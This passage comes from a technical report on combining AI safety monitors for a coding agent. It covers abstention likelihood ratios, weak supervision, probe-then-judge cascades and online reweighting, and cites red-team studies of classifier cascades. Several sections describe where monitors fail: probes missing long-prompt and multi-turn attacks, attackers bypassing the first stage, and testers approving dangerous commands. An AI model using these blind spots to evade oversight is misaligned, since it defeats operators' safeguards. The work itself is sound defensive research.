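Leaving a silent monitor out of the sum gives its silence a likelihood ratio of 1, which is correct only if the monitor is silent equally often on harmful and harmless actions.

Suppose the code critic abstains when it cannot follow the code, and that people or programs trying to hide something tend to write convoluted code. The critic might then abstain on 60% of harmful actions and 30% of harmless ones, so an abstention has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of harm. If the scanner and the probe have both flagged an action, the critic's abstention raises the probability of harm from 71% to 83%.

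How much this helps depends on the number of audits. If the operator can audit only 40 actions a day, knowing whether the critic was silent raises the expected number of harmful actions found from 7.1 to 9.1, even without using the critic's verdicts. This is because the operator can start with the roughly one-third of the scanner's lone flags on which the critic was silent. With 100 audits a day, the operator can check most of the scanner's flags anyway, so the number rises only from 11.2 to 11.5.

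Silence can also be evidence against harm. In the first table of the coding-agent example, the critic was silent on 12 of the 20 harmful actions and 7,488 of the 9,980 harmless ones, a ratio of 0.8. For a scanner that can only flag or stay silent, the flag rates determine the ratio for silence. The broader scanner is silent on 40% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones, so its silence has a ratio of 0.4.

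The same reasoning changes the weight of a verdict from a monitor that is awake. The full ratio is the product of two parts:

P(awake | harmful) / P(awake | harmless) × P(verdict | awake, harmful) / P(verdict | awake, harmless)

The original secrets scanner was awake on 3 of 20 harmful actions and 197 of 9,980 harmless ones, so it was 7.6 times as likely to be awake on a harmful action as on a harmless one. Where it was awake, it flagged every harmful action and about 10% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 9.9. Multiplying the two ratios gives 75. An operator who measured the scanner only where it was awake, and used 9.9 as its weight, would badly undervalue its flags.

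Sensor networks have long had to handle missing reports, because sensors save power by not transmitting. *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (2015) studies networks in which each sensor sends only its most informative observations, and a central computer combines them using a Neyman–Pearson rule. The computer has each sensor's rule for transmitting, so a missing report means that the observation fell in that sensor's "no-send" region. Similarly, a probe with two thresholds abstains when an action's score falls between them. The likelihood ratio for an abstention is the share of harmful actions that score between the thresholds divided by the share of harmless actions that do.

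A monitor's silences can have causes with little in common, so an operator who logs the reasons can estimate a separate ratio for each rather than one for all silences. The ratio is exactly 1 if the operator skipped the monitor at random. It is also 1 if the decision to skip depended only on other monitors' verdicts and those verdicts are already in the sum.

All these ratios assume that the monitors will keep abstaining on the same kinds of action. On a new project with little code to review, the critic would abstain more often on harmless actions, and the operator would have to measure the critic's ratio again.

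### What unlabelled cases reveal

The probabilities for harmless actions are fairly easy to obtain, because nearly all actions are harmless. The broader scanner flags 1.12% of all actions and 1% of harmless ones, so its overall flag rate is a good stand-in for its false-positive rate. Bayes' rule can also use the overall rate directly. If *v* is the whole combination of verdicts and silences on an action, then:

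P(harmful | *v*) = P(harmful) × P(*v* | harmful) / P(*v*)

The operator can estimate P(*v*) by counting combinations of outputs in ordinary unlabelled traffic. Suppose there are three narrow monitors, each of which can flag an action, clear it or stay silent, and one general judge that must flag or clear it. They have 54 possible combinations, few enough to count over a few weeks. The operator then needs to assume the monitors are conditionally independent only for harmful actions, which are too rare for counting combinations. With dozens of monitors, there are too many combinations to count even in unlabelled traffic.

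The remaining probabilities, those for harmful actions, normally require labelled harmful cases. The field of *weak supervision* tries to estimate even these without labels. It was originally developed to produce training data cheaply. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), experts write short programs called labelling functions instead of labelling examples by hand. One such function looks for sentences in medical papers reporting that a chemical causes a disease. It returns "true" if the word "causes" appears between the two names with the chemical first, returns "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word does not appear between them.

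Snorkel runs all the functions on unlabelled data and fits a statistical model with the true label as a hidden variable. For each function, the model has one parameter for how often it gives a label and another for how often that label is correct. The model can also include parameters for pairs of functions that tend to agree. Fitting searches for the parameter values that make the observed votes most probable. Weighting the functions this way improved the final classifiers by 5.81% over an unweighted combination.

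The benefit of weighting votes depends on how many functions vote on each example. Weighting helps little when few examples receive more than one vote, because there are few disagreements to resolve. It also helps little when every example receives a great many votes from functions that are right more often than not, because a simple majority is then nearly always correct. Ratner and colleagues found gains over majority vote of 7.0 points on a radiology task with 2.3 votes per example and 4.9 points on a task with 1.8. Two tasks with 1.2 votes per example gained 0.1 and 2.8 points.

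In the coding-agent example, an operator with limited audits has to rank the flags, and weights matter for ranking even when only one monitor gives a verdict. A lone flag with a ratio of 60 should come before a lone flag with a ratio of 20. By Snorkel's measure, weighting would seem to offer little here, because the four original monitors together give about 1.4 verdicts per action and the narrow ones together give fewer than 0.4. But that measure concerns choosing the right label for each example rather than ranking flags.

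### Recovering accuracy from agreement

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to measure a monitor's accuracy without knowing any correct answers, using only three monitors and some algebra.

Write each verdict as +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and do the same for the unknown truth *Y*. Let *a*₁ be the average of *v*₁*Y*, which equals twice the first monitor's accuracy minus 1. A perfect monitor has *a* = 1, and one that guesses at random has *a* = 0. If the monitors make independent errors, the average of *v*₁*v*₂ is *a*₁*a*₂, since *Y*² is always 1. The operator can observe that average, because it is the rate at which the two monitors agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Three monitors make three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. The solution for the first monitor is:

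|*a*₁| = √(E[*v*₁*v*₂] × E[*v*₁*v*₃] / E[*v*₂*v*₃])

Suppose the first and second monitors agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives *a*₁ = 0.8, so the first monitor is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

Agreement rates determine only the absolute value of *a*₁, because they would not change if every monitor gave the opposite verdict each time. The data therefore cannot distinguish three good monitors from three that are reliably wrong, so the operator has to assume that most of them are better than chance. With more than three monitors, each one belongs to several triplets. In the paper's tests, picking triplets at random instead of averaging over them lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

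Monitors that are barely better than chance also make the estimates less stable. The paper's upper limit on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the smallest *a*, so the limit is about 1,000 times higher if the weakest monitor is right 60% of the time than if it is right 90% of the time. Actual errors may be far below the limit, but this is a good reason not to add weak monitors simply because they are available.

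This version of the method also assumes each monitor is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases. That assumption is a poor fit for rare harm, where a monitor can be 99.8% accurate by calling everything harmless. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) allowed a separate accuracy for each label a source can give. Its model can also handle *unipolar* sources, which either give one particular label or abstain, as a secrets scanner does. Modelling such sources accounted for 2.8 points of the method's 6.8-point average advantage over majority vote.

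Even with separate accuracies, the method has little data to learn from when harm is rare. The broader scanner and the probe both flag the same action 6.8 times a day on average, compared with the 2.3 times expected if their flags were unrelated. Only the excess of 4.5 joint flags a day provides information about how well the two monitors catch harm. The operator could measure this excess fairly precisely over several months. But if both monitors also raised false alarms on the same five dummy passwords each day, the excess would double and the method would greatly overestimate their recall.

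### Abstentions in weak supervision

Much of this work allows abstentions but treats them as neutral. The Snorkel paper represents an abstention as a vote of 0 in its analysis of weighted voting. Fu's team encoded a positive vote as the pair (1, −1) and a negative vote as (−1, 1). They encoded an abstention as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, so it carries no information about the label. *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) explicitly assumes that abstaining sources do not affect the label.

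Treating an abstention as neutral works far better than forcing a verdict. When Fu and colleagues replaced abstentions with random votes, performance fell by 25.6 points. Neutral treatment is also a sensible approximation when an abstention carries little information. In one of their tasks, finding television interviews with the US senator Bernie Sanders, his name in the transcript was strong evidence of an interview, but its absence was only weak evidence against one, because people seldom repeat a guest's name after introducing him.

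An operator can treat silence as a third possible verdict, rather than as neutral, and estimate how often each monitor is silent on harmful and on harmless actions. This raises the number of probabilities to estimate for each monitor from two to four, so it needs more data. In flippers, a weak-supervision library, the function that predicts labels offers this choice through an option to ignore abstentions, which is off by default.

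### Weaver

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, applies weak supervision to language models that check other models' answers. For each verifier *i*, it estimates the probability *t*ᵢ that the verifier accepts a correct answer and the probability *f*ᵢ that it accepts a wrong one. If a share *π* of answers is correct, verifier *i* should accept a share *πt*ᵢ + (1 − *π*)*f*ᵢ of all answers. Under conditional independence, verifiers *i* and *j* should both accept a share *πt*ᵢ*t*ⱼ + (1 − *π*)*f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ. Weaver searches for the values of *t* and *f* that best match the observed shares, then uses Bayes' rule to score each answer.

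A few labels are still necessary. The team labelled answers to about 1% of the questions to estimate *π* and to choose the threshold at which each score counts as acceptance. Average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Choosing thresholds with these labels raised it to 84.5%, and labelling 5% raised it to 87.5%. Labelling more made no further difference.

Weaver also discards verifiers that give nearly the same verdict every time, because they add noise to the estimates. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, it drops any verifier that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of answers. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops only verifiers that accept more than 80%. In a separate test, discarding verifiers at both extremes raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. When harm is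 rare, a filter of this kind must not discard monitors that call almost everything harmless, because nearly all cases are harmless.

With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver picked a correct one 87.7% of the time on average over four benchmarks. A plain average of ten highly ranked verifiers reached 69.1%, choosing the most common answer reached 72.2%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. These are large gains from very few labels, but the team had also used labels earlier to exclude reward models, one of the two types of verifier, that did no better than random selection on the benchmarks' training questions.

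Choosing the best of 100 answers is also much easier than finding two harmful actions in a thousand. The verifiers could disagree about many correct and many wrong answers, and Weaver had to pick only one good answer per question.

### A version of Weaver for verifiers that abstain

Weaver's verifiers had to accept or reject every answer. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) adapted Weaver to verifiers that can abstain. The verifiers judged whether a computer-generated room or poster matched a written description, such as a bedroom with identical nightstands placed symmetrically. For each of 26 descriptions, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs that checked the layout's geometry and returned "true", "false" or "abstain". A person labelled about ten of the 100 layouts for each description.

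The team used a weak-supervision algorithm that accepts abstentions and added two filters. The first dropped any program that gave the same response, including "abstain", on more than 95% of the layouts. The second used the ten or so labelled layouts to keep only programs that did reasonably well on at least one of three measures. The second filter was essential because Weaver failed on this task when it had only its original filter, which removes programs with near-constant verdicts.

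The table shows the F1 score for four ways of combining the verdicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of accepted layouts that match). In the last two columns, the verdicts come from four language models that judged images of the layouts directly, instead of from the programs.

| Method | Programs, rooms | Programs, posters | Model judges, rooms | Model judges, posters |
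|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver with abstentions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Majority of non-abstaining verifiers | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Best single verifier on the labelled layouts | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

With the programs, Weaver scored best or tied for best on 18 of the 26 tasks. Majority vote was usually competitive but sometimes failed completely. On one poster task it scored 0.06, while the best single program scored 0.95. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to programs that wrongly rejected most good layouts and outvoted the rest. Logistic regression was the best method on four tasks and the worst on nine, about what one would expect from ten labels.

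With the model judges, Weaver did worse than majority vote in both domains. There were only four judges, and they were poor at spatial reasoning, so the assumption that most verifiers carry a useful signal was probably false. Estimating weights from agreement is therefore risky for a new set of monitors until the operator has at least checked them against some labelled cases.

Part of Weaver's advantage with the programs may come from the labelled filter rather than its weights. Positive cases were also far more common in the study than they would be for an operator. Between 14% and 83% of the layouts matched their descriptions, while 0.2% of actions in the coding-agent example were harmful.

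The abstention filter is a particular problem for specialists. The original secrets scanner abstains on 98% of actions, so a 95% limit would remove it, even though a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 75. The probe abstains on 90% and would stay. Dropping monitors that rarely give a verdict makes sense when estimating accuracy from agreement, because they overlap with the others too rarely for their agreement rates to be reliable, but their verdicts can still be useful. The operator can leave such a monitor out of the fitting, measure its likelihood ratio on labelled cases within its scope, and add the logarithm of that ratio to the combined signal whenever the monitor gives a verdict.

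## Calling cheap monitors first and expensive ones only when needed

An operator who runs every monitor on every action pays for many verdicts that change nothing. In a *cascade*, a cheap monitor scores every input, and the operator calls a more expensive one only when the cheap monitor's score is inconclusive. On all other inputs, the expensive monitor gives no verdict because the operator didn't call it, so the missing verdict adds no evidence beyond the cheap monitor's score.

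### A cascade for the coding agent

Suppose the operator has a probe that, unlike the narrow probe in the earlier example, scores all 10,000 of the coding agent's daily actions. The operator sets two thresholds on the score. Actions below the lower threshold go ahead. Actions between the thresholds go to the general judge, and people audit the ones it flags. Actions above the upper threshold go straight to audit, because they would be audited whatever the judge decided.

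The counts below are invented. The judge has the same rates as before, and the last two columns show where its 16 correct flags and 100 false alarms would fall.

| Probe's score | Next step | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Harmful actions the judge would flag | Harmless actions the judge would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow | 3 | 9,477 | 2 | 43 |
| Middle | General judge | 12 | 488 | 9 | 49 |
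| High | Audit | 5 | 15 | 5 | 8 |

If *m* is the share of actions in the middle band and *q* is the share that people audit, then:

expected cost per action = cost of probe + *m* × cost of judge + *q* × cost of audit

Here *m* is 5%. People audit the 20 high-scoring actions and the judge's 58 flags from the middle band, so *q* is 0.78%. Suppose a probe score costs a thousandth of a cent, a call to the judge costs one cent and an audit costs $5. The day's computation then costs $5.10, compared with $100 for running the judge on everything. With audits included, the cascade costs $395, while running the judge on everything and using all 100 audits costs $600. The cascade cuts the cost of computation by 95% but the total by only about a third, because most of the money pays for people's time.

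Since nearly all actions are harmless, *m* depends almost entirely on how often harmless actions score in the middle. In *StepShield*, a 2026 benchmark of agents that misbehave partway through a task, for example, a free pattern-matching monitor settled 74.2% of the agents' steps without a call to a language model. The saving stayed about the same whatever share of the agents misbehaved.

The cascade's recall, assuming that audits always recognise harm, is:

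recall = share of harmful actions that score high + share that score in the middle × judge's recall in the middle band

This gives 25% + 60% × 75% = 70%. The calculation has to use the judge's 75% recall on the actions it receives, not its 80% recall over the whole day.

The judge's higher recall would not help the operator much. If the judge ran on every action, auditing a random 100 of its 116 flags would find about 14 harmful actions. The cascade also finds 14, with 78 audits. The probe removes 43 of the judge's false alarms but misses two harmful actions that the judge would have flagged.

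### What the first stage lets through

The probe gives three of the 20 harmful actions low scores, so neither the judge nor a person ever receives them. Recall therefore cannot exceed 85%, even with a perfect judge or more stages after it. The operator can lower the first threshold, improve the probe, or run another cheap monitor alongside it. For instance, a secrets scanner could check every action and send any it flags to the judge, whatever the probe's score.

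The loss is also hard to notice. If people used the 22 spare audits on randomly chosen low-scoring actions, they would find a harmful one about once every five months. An operator who looks only at escalated cases will therefore overestimate the probe's recall.

Each added stage in a cascade can lose more harmful cases. If each of three stages passes on 95% of the harmful cases it receives, only 86% reach the end. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses a series of probes to stop agent runs that are likely to fail, avoids this by setting one recall target for the whole series. That target is for keeping successful runs rather than catching harmful actions, but the arithmetic is the same.

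### Probes and retrained layers as first stages

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compared first-stage monitors for detecting prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The second stage was always a classifier built from the largest model in the study. For the first stage, they tried probes, smaller language models, and a version of the protected model with only its final layer retrained as a classifier, which reuses the computation of all the earlier layers. They trained these monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on a set of harmless prompts and about 6,500 harmful ones, including 2,500 from people who had attacked an earlier system.

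The retrained layer and one of the probes worked best, each cutting computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. This probe keeps a running average of its scores through the prompt and uses the highest value that average reaches, so a short harmful passage still counts in a long text.

The formula shows how selective a first stage must be to cut compute tenfold. In the study's illustrative figures, the retrained layer uses 4.25% as much compute as the large model, and the probe uses 0.1%. To keep the total at 10%, the retrained layer can pass at most 5.75% of harmless prompts to the large model, while the probe can pass up to 9.9%.

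Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The team attributes this to the two stages making different errors, which let the first stage remove more false alarms than correct detections, as the probe does in the table above. This advantage may disappear against a determined attacker. The people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts were not targeting these classifiers, and anyone who could reliably get past the first stage would never reach the second.

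### Cascades under attack

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested cascades by paying people to try to break them. Each participant looked for a single strategy that would make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

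| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each response together with its prompt | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

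In the first cascade, the small model cost a third as much per input as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. It therefore accounted for 77% of the total cost, so a better second stage could have saved little. Replacing the small model with a probe made the system about eight times cheaper. Some of the saving in the table comes from the newer second-stage classifier rather than from cascading, since that classifier alone cut costs threefold.

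The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model. For these cases, the system took a weighted sum of the two monitors' log-odds scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the language model. The probe and the language model ranked attacks less similarly than two language models did, which helps explain why combining them worked well. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a similar cascade stopped more attacks than the language model alone, using a hundredth of the computation.

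The evidence on cost is much stronger than the evidence on robustness. If the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the system in the first row, the chance would be about 12%. Experts outside the paid programme also found strategies that defeated the two-model cascade across the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

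### Prompts unlike the probe's training data

If the first monitor in a cascade fails to flag one kind of input, the later monitors never receive it. Kramár and colleagues measured how badly their short-prompt probes did on long prompts of up to about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of the text, missed 88%, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. One probe that used the highest scores instead of an average missed no attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe takes the highest of many averages over ten-token windows. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3% but made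 training 22 times more expensive.

The selected probe did worse on other unfamiliar inputs. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those generated by automated red-teaming, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. These rates come from a single threshold, and a cascade could use a lower one to pass more attacks to Flash. Still, an operator should measure the first stage's recall separately for each kind of attack.

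The cascade passed between 3% and 8% of prompts to Flash (the paper gives both figures) and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars overlap. The measure also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the lower error does not mean that the cascade missed fewer attacks.

### Two passes by the same model

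Claude Code's action classifier is a cascade that uses the same language model for both stages. In the first stage, the model gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "block", it gets the same input again and reasons through it before deciding.

Anthropic reports that the first pass alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the real cases in which the agent overreached. Adding the second pass changes these rates to 0.4% and 17%, as given earlier. More than half of the misses therefore occur in the second pass. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

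In Anthropic's figures, a block from the first pass has a likelihood ratio of about 11, and a block from the full pipeline has one of about 208. The reasoning step evidently made the second pass's errors different enough to remove most of the false alarms. These figures do not fit the strong claim in *Agentic Security* (2026) that two prompts to one model are really "one detector with extra latency" because the second pass will repeat the errors of the first. They give no reason, however, to expect the same improvement from two prompts that both ask for a quick answer.

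The final stage can fail too, because people miss some harmful actions. For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were busy with other work and did not know what the study was measuring, so a dedicated auditor should do much better. But the decline suggests that sending people too many cases could lower the audits' recall.

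### Choosing what to call under a budget

The thresholds in a cascade interact. Raising the first one reduces the number of calls to the second stage, and both thresholds affect how many cases reach the most expensive stage. For document filtering, *CascadeFilter* (2026) therefore searches for the cheapest pair of thresholds that meets an accuracy target. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that narrowing the middle band in a pipeline for blocking unsafe prompts led to fewer expensive calls but more misses.

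Kramár's team found an efficient way to search for the two thresholds. Their method sorts labelled cases by the probe's score and starts from a policy that sends every case to the language model. The operator can save a call at either end, by letting the probe clear the lowest-scoring remaining case or flag the highest-scoring one. After smoothing the error curves for the two ends, the method repeatedly chooses the saving that adds less error, until the remaining calls fit the budget. If the budget falls between two pairs of thresholds, the operator can use one pair for a random share of cases and the other pair for the rest.

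The same reasoning applies to the 22 spare audits in the example. Suppose the 500 actions just below the lower threshold include one of the two harmful actions that the judge would flag, along with 15 of its false alarms. Lowering the threshold to include them would cost $5 in judge calls and $80 in audits, and would raise recall from 70% to 75%. Alternatively, the operator could run the judge on all 9,480 low-scoring actions for about $95. This would produce 45 flags, and auditing 22 of them at random for another $110 would also find about one harmful action, but the total of about $205 is more than twice the $85 cost of lowering the threshold.

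With many monitors, the operator also has to choose which ones to call and in what order. The Neyman–Pearson rule doesn't cover this choice, because it ranks actions only after the verdicts are in. A call is worth making only if its result could change the decision. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses two stages in a fixed order, and cites Tim Hua and colleagues' *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) on the more general problem of combining several monitors under a cost limit.

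A cascade can also fit inside one monitor. The probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) first computes a simple linear score, and adds more compute-intensive terms only while the estimated probability of harm remains uncertain. Such a probe could reduce the number of calls to a language model, but it would still miss any harmful input whose linear score indicates safety with high confidence.

### Passing findings on as hints

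An operator can also give one monitor's findings to another. If the secrets scanner flags a string, the operator can add a note about it to the text that the general judge reads. The judge can then use the surrounding code to distinguish a real credential from a dummy key, which the scanner's likelihood ratio cannot do for a single case. The judge still has to run, so the note saves no computation. Because the judge's verdict now reflects the scanner's finding, adding the scanner's weight to the combined signal would count the same evidence twice.

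In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether hints helped six inexpensive language models judge records of an agent's system-administration work. In 1,037 of the records, the agent had a hidden harmful aim. Some hints came from two security scanners, Gitleaks, which finds credentials, and YARA, which matches patterns of suspicious text. Others described how the agent's actions were connected and whether the user's task permitted them. Together, the hints raised recall by up to 19 percentage points at a 5% false-positive rate, but little of that gain came from the scanners.

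The team measured the scanners' contribution by removing their flags and leaving the other hints in place. It tested three of the models this way, on 200 harmful and 200 harmless records.

| Model used as monitor | Recall without scanner flags | Recall with scanner flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 48% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 42% | 43% |

The largest gain, three points, is six records out of 200, which could easily be chance. The other hints may have pointed the judge to some of the same actions. The team did not test scanner flags on their own, so the flags could be more useful to a judge that gets no other hints. An operator who already runs a scanner can try giving its flags to the judge with little extra work, but should measure the judge's recall with and without the flags before relying on them.

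## Updating the weights as outcomes arrive

Weights fitted to past cases go out of date when the agent, its users or the monitors change. Online learning offers rules for correcting the weights after each new outcome. The rules below assume that the operator learns the outcome of every case, but in practice audits reveal only a small share of outcomes.

### The SBayes algorithm

Freund and colleagues, whose guarantees hold even against an adversary who picks the predictions and outcomes, call their algorithm for log loss SBayes. Each awake monitor *i* predicts a probability of harm *x*ᵢ. The algorithm keeps a weight *p*ᵢ for every monitor, with all the weights adding up to 1, and takes three steps in each round:

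1. It forecasts the weighted average of the awake monitors' predictions, *ŷ* = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ, with both sums over the awake monitors only.
2. If the case was harmful, it multiplies each awake monitor's weight by *x*ᵢ/*ŷ*. If the case was harmless, it multiplies the weight by (1 − *x*ᵢ)/(1 − *ŷ*).
3. It leaves the silent monitors' weights unchanged.

The second step keeps the awake monitors' total weight the same, so one can gain weight only if another awake monitor loses some. The table shows this for three monitors that start with equal weights.

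| | A | B | C | Combined forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | | |
| Round 1 predictions | 0.8 | 0.2 | silent | 0.5 | harmful |
| Weights after round 1 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.333 | | |
| Round 2 predictions | silent | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.457 | harmless |
| Weights after round 2 | 0.533 | 0.221 | 0.246 | | |
| Round 3 predictions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.669 | |

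In round 1, the algorithm multiplies A's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B's by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In round 2, B gains weight from C because B's prediction was closer to the truth. When all three are awake in round 3, the combined forecast is 0.669, while a plain average would be 0.567.

A monitor gains weight only when it predicts the outcome better than the combined forecast. Suppose the combined forecast gives a 1% chance of harm and a monitor with little weight gives 50%. If the case is harmful, the monitor's weight rises 50-fold. If the case is harmless, its weight roughly halves. One catch like this offsets between five and six such false alarms, so a monitor that finds rare harm can keep its weight despite some false alarms.

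If only one monitor is awake, the forecast equals its prediction, and its weight stays the same however wrong it was. In the coding-agent example, the general judge is the only monitor awake on 6,700 of the 10,000 daily actions, so SBayes would not adjust the judge's weight after any of them. The operator can fix this by adding a dummy monitor that always predicts the base rate of 0.2%. The judge will then lose weight whenever it does worse than the base rate.

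A monitor that predicts exactly 0 or 1 would permanently lose all its weight after a single mistake. *Sleeping Experts in On-line Prediction* (Kalnishkan, 2014) limited predictions to between 0.01 and 0.99 in a test on exam answers. For harm with a base rate of 0.2%, the lower limit would have to be much smaller, since 0.01 is five times the base rate.

SBayes averages the monitors' probabilities instead of adding up their evidence as the likelihood-ratio rule does. In the earlier example, a flag from the broader scanner alone implied a 10.7% chance of harm, a flag from the probe alone 3.9%, and the two together 71%. When both flag, SBayes would put the chance between 3.9% and 10.7%, whatever the weights. An operator who wants the benefit of both methods can enter the likelihood-ratio score as one more monitor. SBayes will then give it more weight if its forecasts prove better than those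 of the individual monitors.

The same device can make use of a monitor's silence. SBayes ignores silent monitors when it makes a forecast, but the code critic in the earlier example abstained twice as often on harmful actions as on harmless ones. The operator can add a specialist that is awake only when the critic abstains. Its forecast is the share of actions that have proved harmful among those on which the critic abstained.

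### Why the update works

Theorem 1 in the paper compares SBayes with any fixed mixture *u* of the monitors, where *u*ᵢ is monitor *i*'s share. Write *E* for the set of awake monitors in a round, *u*(*E*) for their total share of the mixture, and *L* for log loss. For any sequence of awake sets, predictions and outcomes:

Σ *u*(*E*) *L*(*ŷ*) ≤ Σ Σ *u*ᵢ *L*(*x*ᵢ) + RE(*u* ‖ *p*₁)

The outer sums run over rounds, and the inner sum runs over the monitors awake in each round. The last term is the *relative entropy* between the mixture *u* and the starting weights *p*₁. For any weights *p*, RE(*u* ‖ *p*) = Σ *u*ᵢ ln(*u*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), which is zero when *p* equals *u* and positive otherwise.

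The proof tracks how far the weights are from *u* before and after a round. Call the old weights *p* and the new ones *p*′. The silent monitors' weights do not change, so their terms cancel. If the case was harmful, each awake monitor's weight changed by a factor of *x*ᵢ/*ŷ*, which gives:

RE(*u* ‖ *p*) − RE(*u* ‖ *p*′) = Σ *u*ᵢ ln(*p*′ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) = Σ *u*ᵢ ln(*x*ᵢ/*ŷ*) = *u*(*E*) *L*(*ŷ*) − Σ *u*ᵢ *L*(*x*ᵢ)

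For a harmless case, 1 − *x*ᵢ and 1 − *ŷ* replace *x*ᵢ and *ŷ*, and the result is the same. This means that if the algorithm does worse than the awake part of the mixture in a round, its weights move closer to the mixture by exactly that amount.

Summing the inequality over all rounds cancels every intermediate relative entropy, leaving the starting relative entropy minus the final one on the left. The final one cannot be negative, so the total excess loss is at most RE(*u* ‖ *p*₁), which proves the theorem.

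We can check this on the first two rounds of the example, using a mixture that is half A and half C. Half of the mixture is awake in each round, so the algorithm's weighted loss is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.611 = 0.652. The mixture's loss is 0.5 × 0.223 + 0.5 × 0.916 = 0.570. The difference is 0.082, and the relative entropy falls by the same amount, from 0.405 to 0.323.

A monitor's *sleeping regret* is the algorithm's loss minus the monitor's loss, counted only over the rounds when the monitor was awake. Under SBayes, a monitor's weight equals its starting weight multiplied by *e* to the power of its sleeping regret. After two rounds, A's sleeping regret is 0.693 − 0.223 = 0.470, so its weight is 0.333 × *e*^0.470 = 0.533. No weight can exceed 1, so with three equal starting weights, a monitor's sleeping regret can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.1.

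### Charging a silent monitor the algorithm's own loss

One way to handle abstentions with an algorithm designed for ordinary experts is to pretend that each silent monitor made the same forecast as the algorithm. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, call this the "abstention trick" and credit it to Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*.

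The definition looks circular, because the forecast depends on predictions that depend on the forecast, but there is only one consistent solution. In round 2 of the example, A is silent and has a weight of 0.533, so the forecast has to satisfy:

*ŷ* = 0.533*ŷ* + 0.133 × 0.1 + 0.333 × 0.6

The solution is 0.457, which equals the weighted average of B and C. The silent monitor then has the same loss as the algorithm, so its weight doesn't change. With log loss, the trick turns the ordinary Bayes algorithm into SBayes.

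The idea also works for other losses. Chernov and Vovk multiply each awake monitor's weight by *e*<sup>*η*(*L* − *ℓ*)</sup>, where *L* is the algorithm's loss, *ℓ* is the monitor's loss, and *η* is a constant that depends on the loss function. For log loss, *η* is 1 and the rule is again SBayes. For squared error on a yes-or-no outcome, *η* is 2 and the algorithm combines the predictions with a slightly different formula.

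The general result allows each monitor to have its own loss function, which can change from round to round. Abstaining is the special case in which a monitor's loss function for that round is zero, both for the monitor and for the algorithm. An operator who can't decide between log loss and squared error can enter every monitor twice, once with each. For log loss, this raises the regret bound by only ln 2, or about 0.7.

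### What goes wrong with other charges

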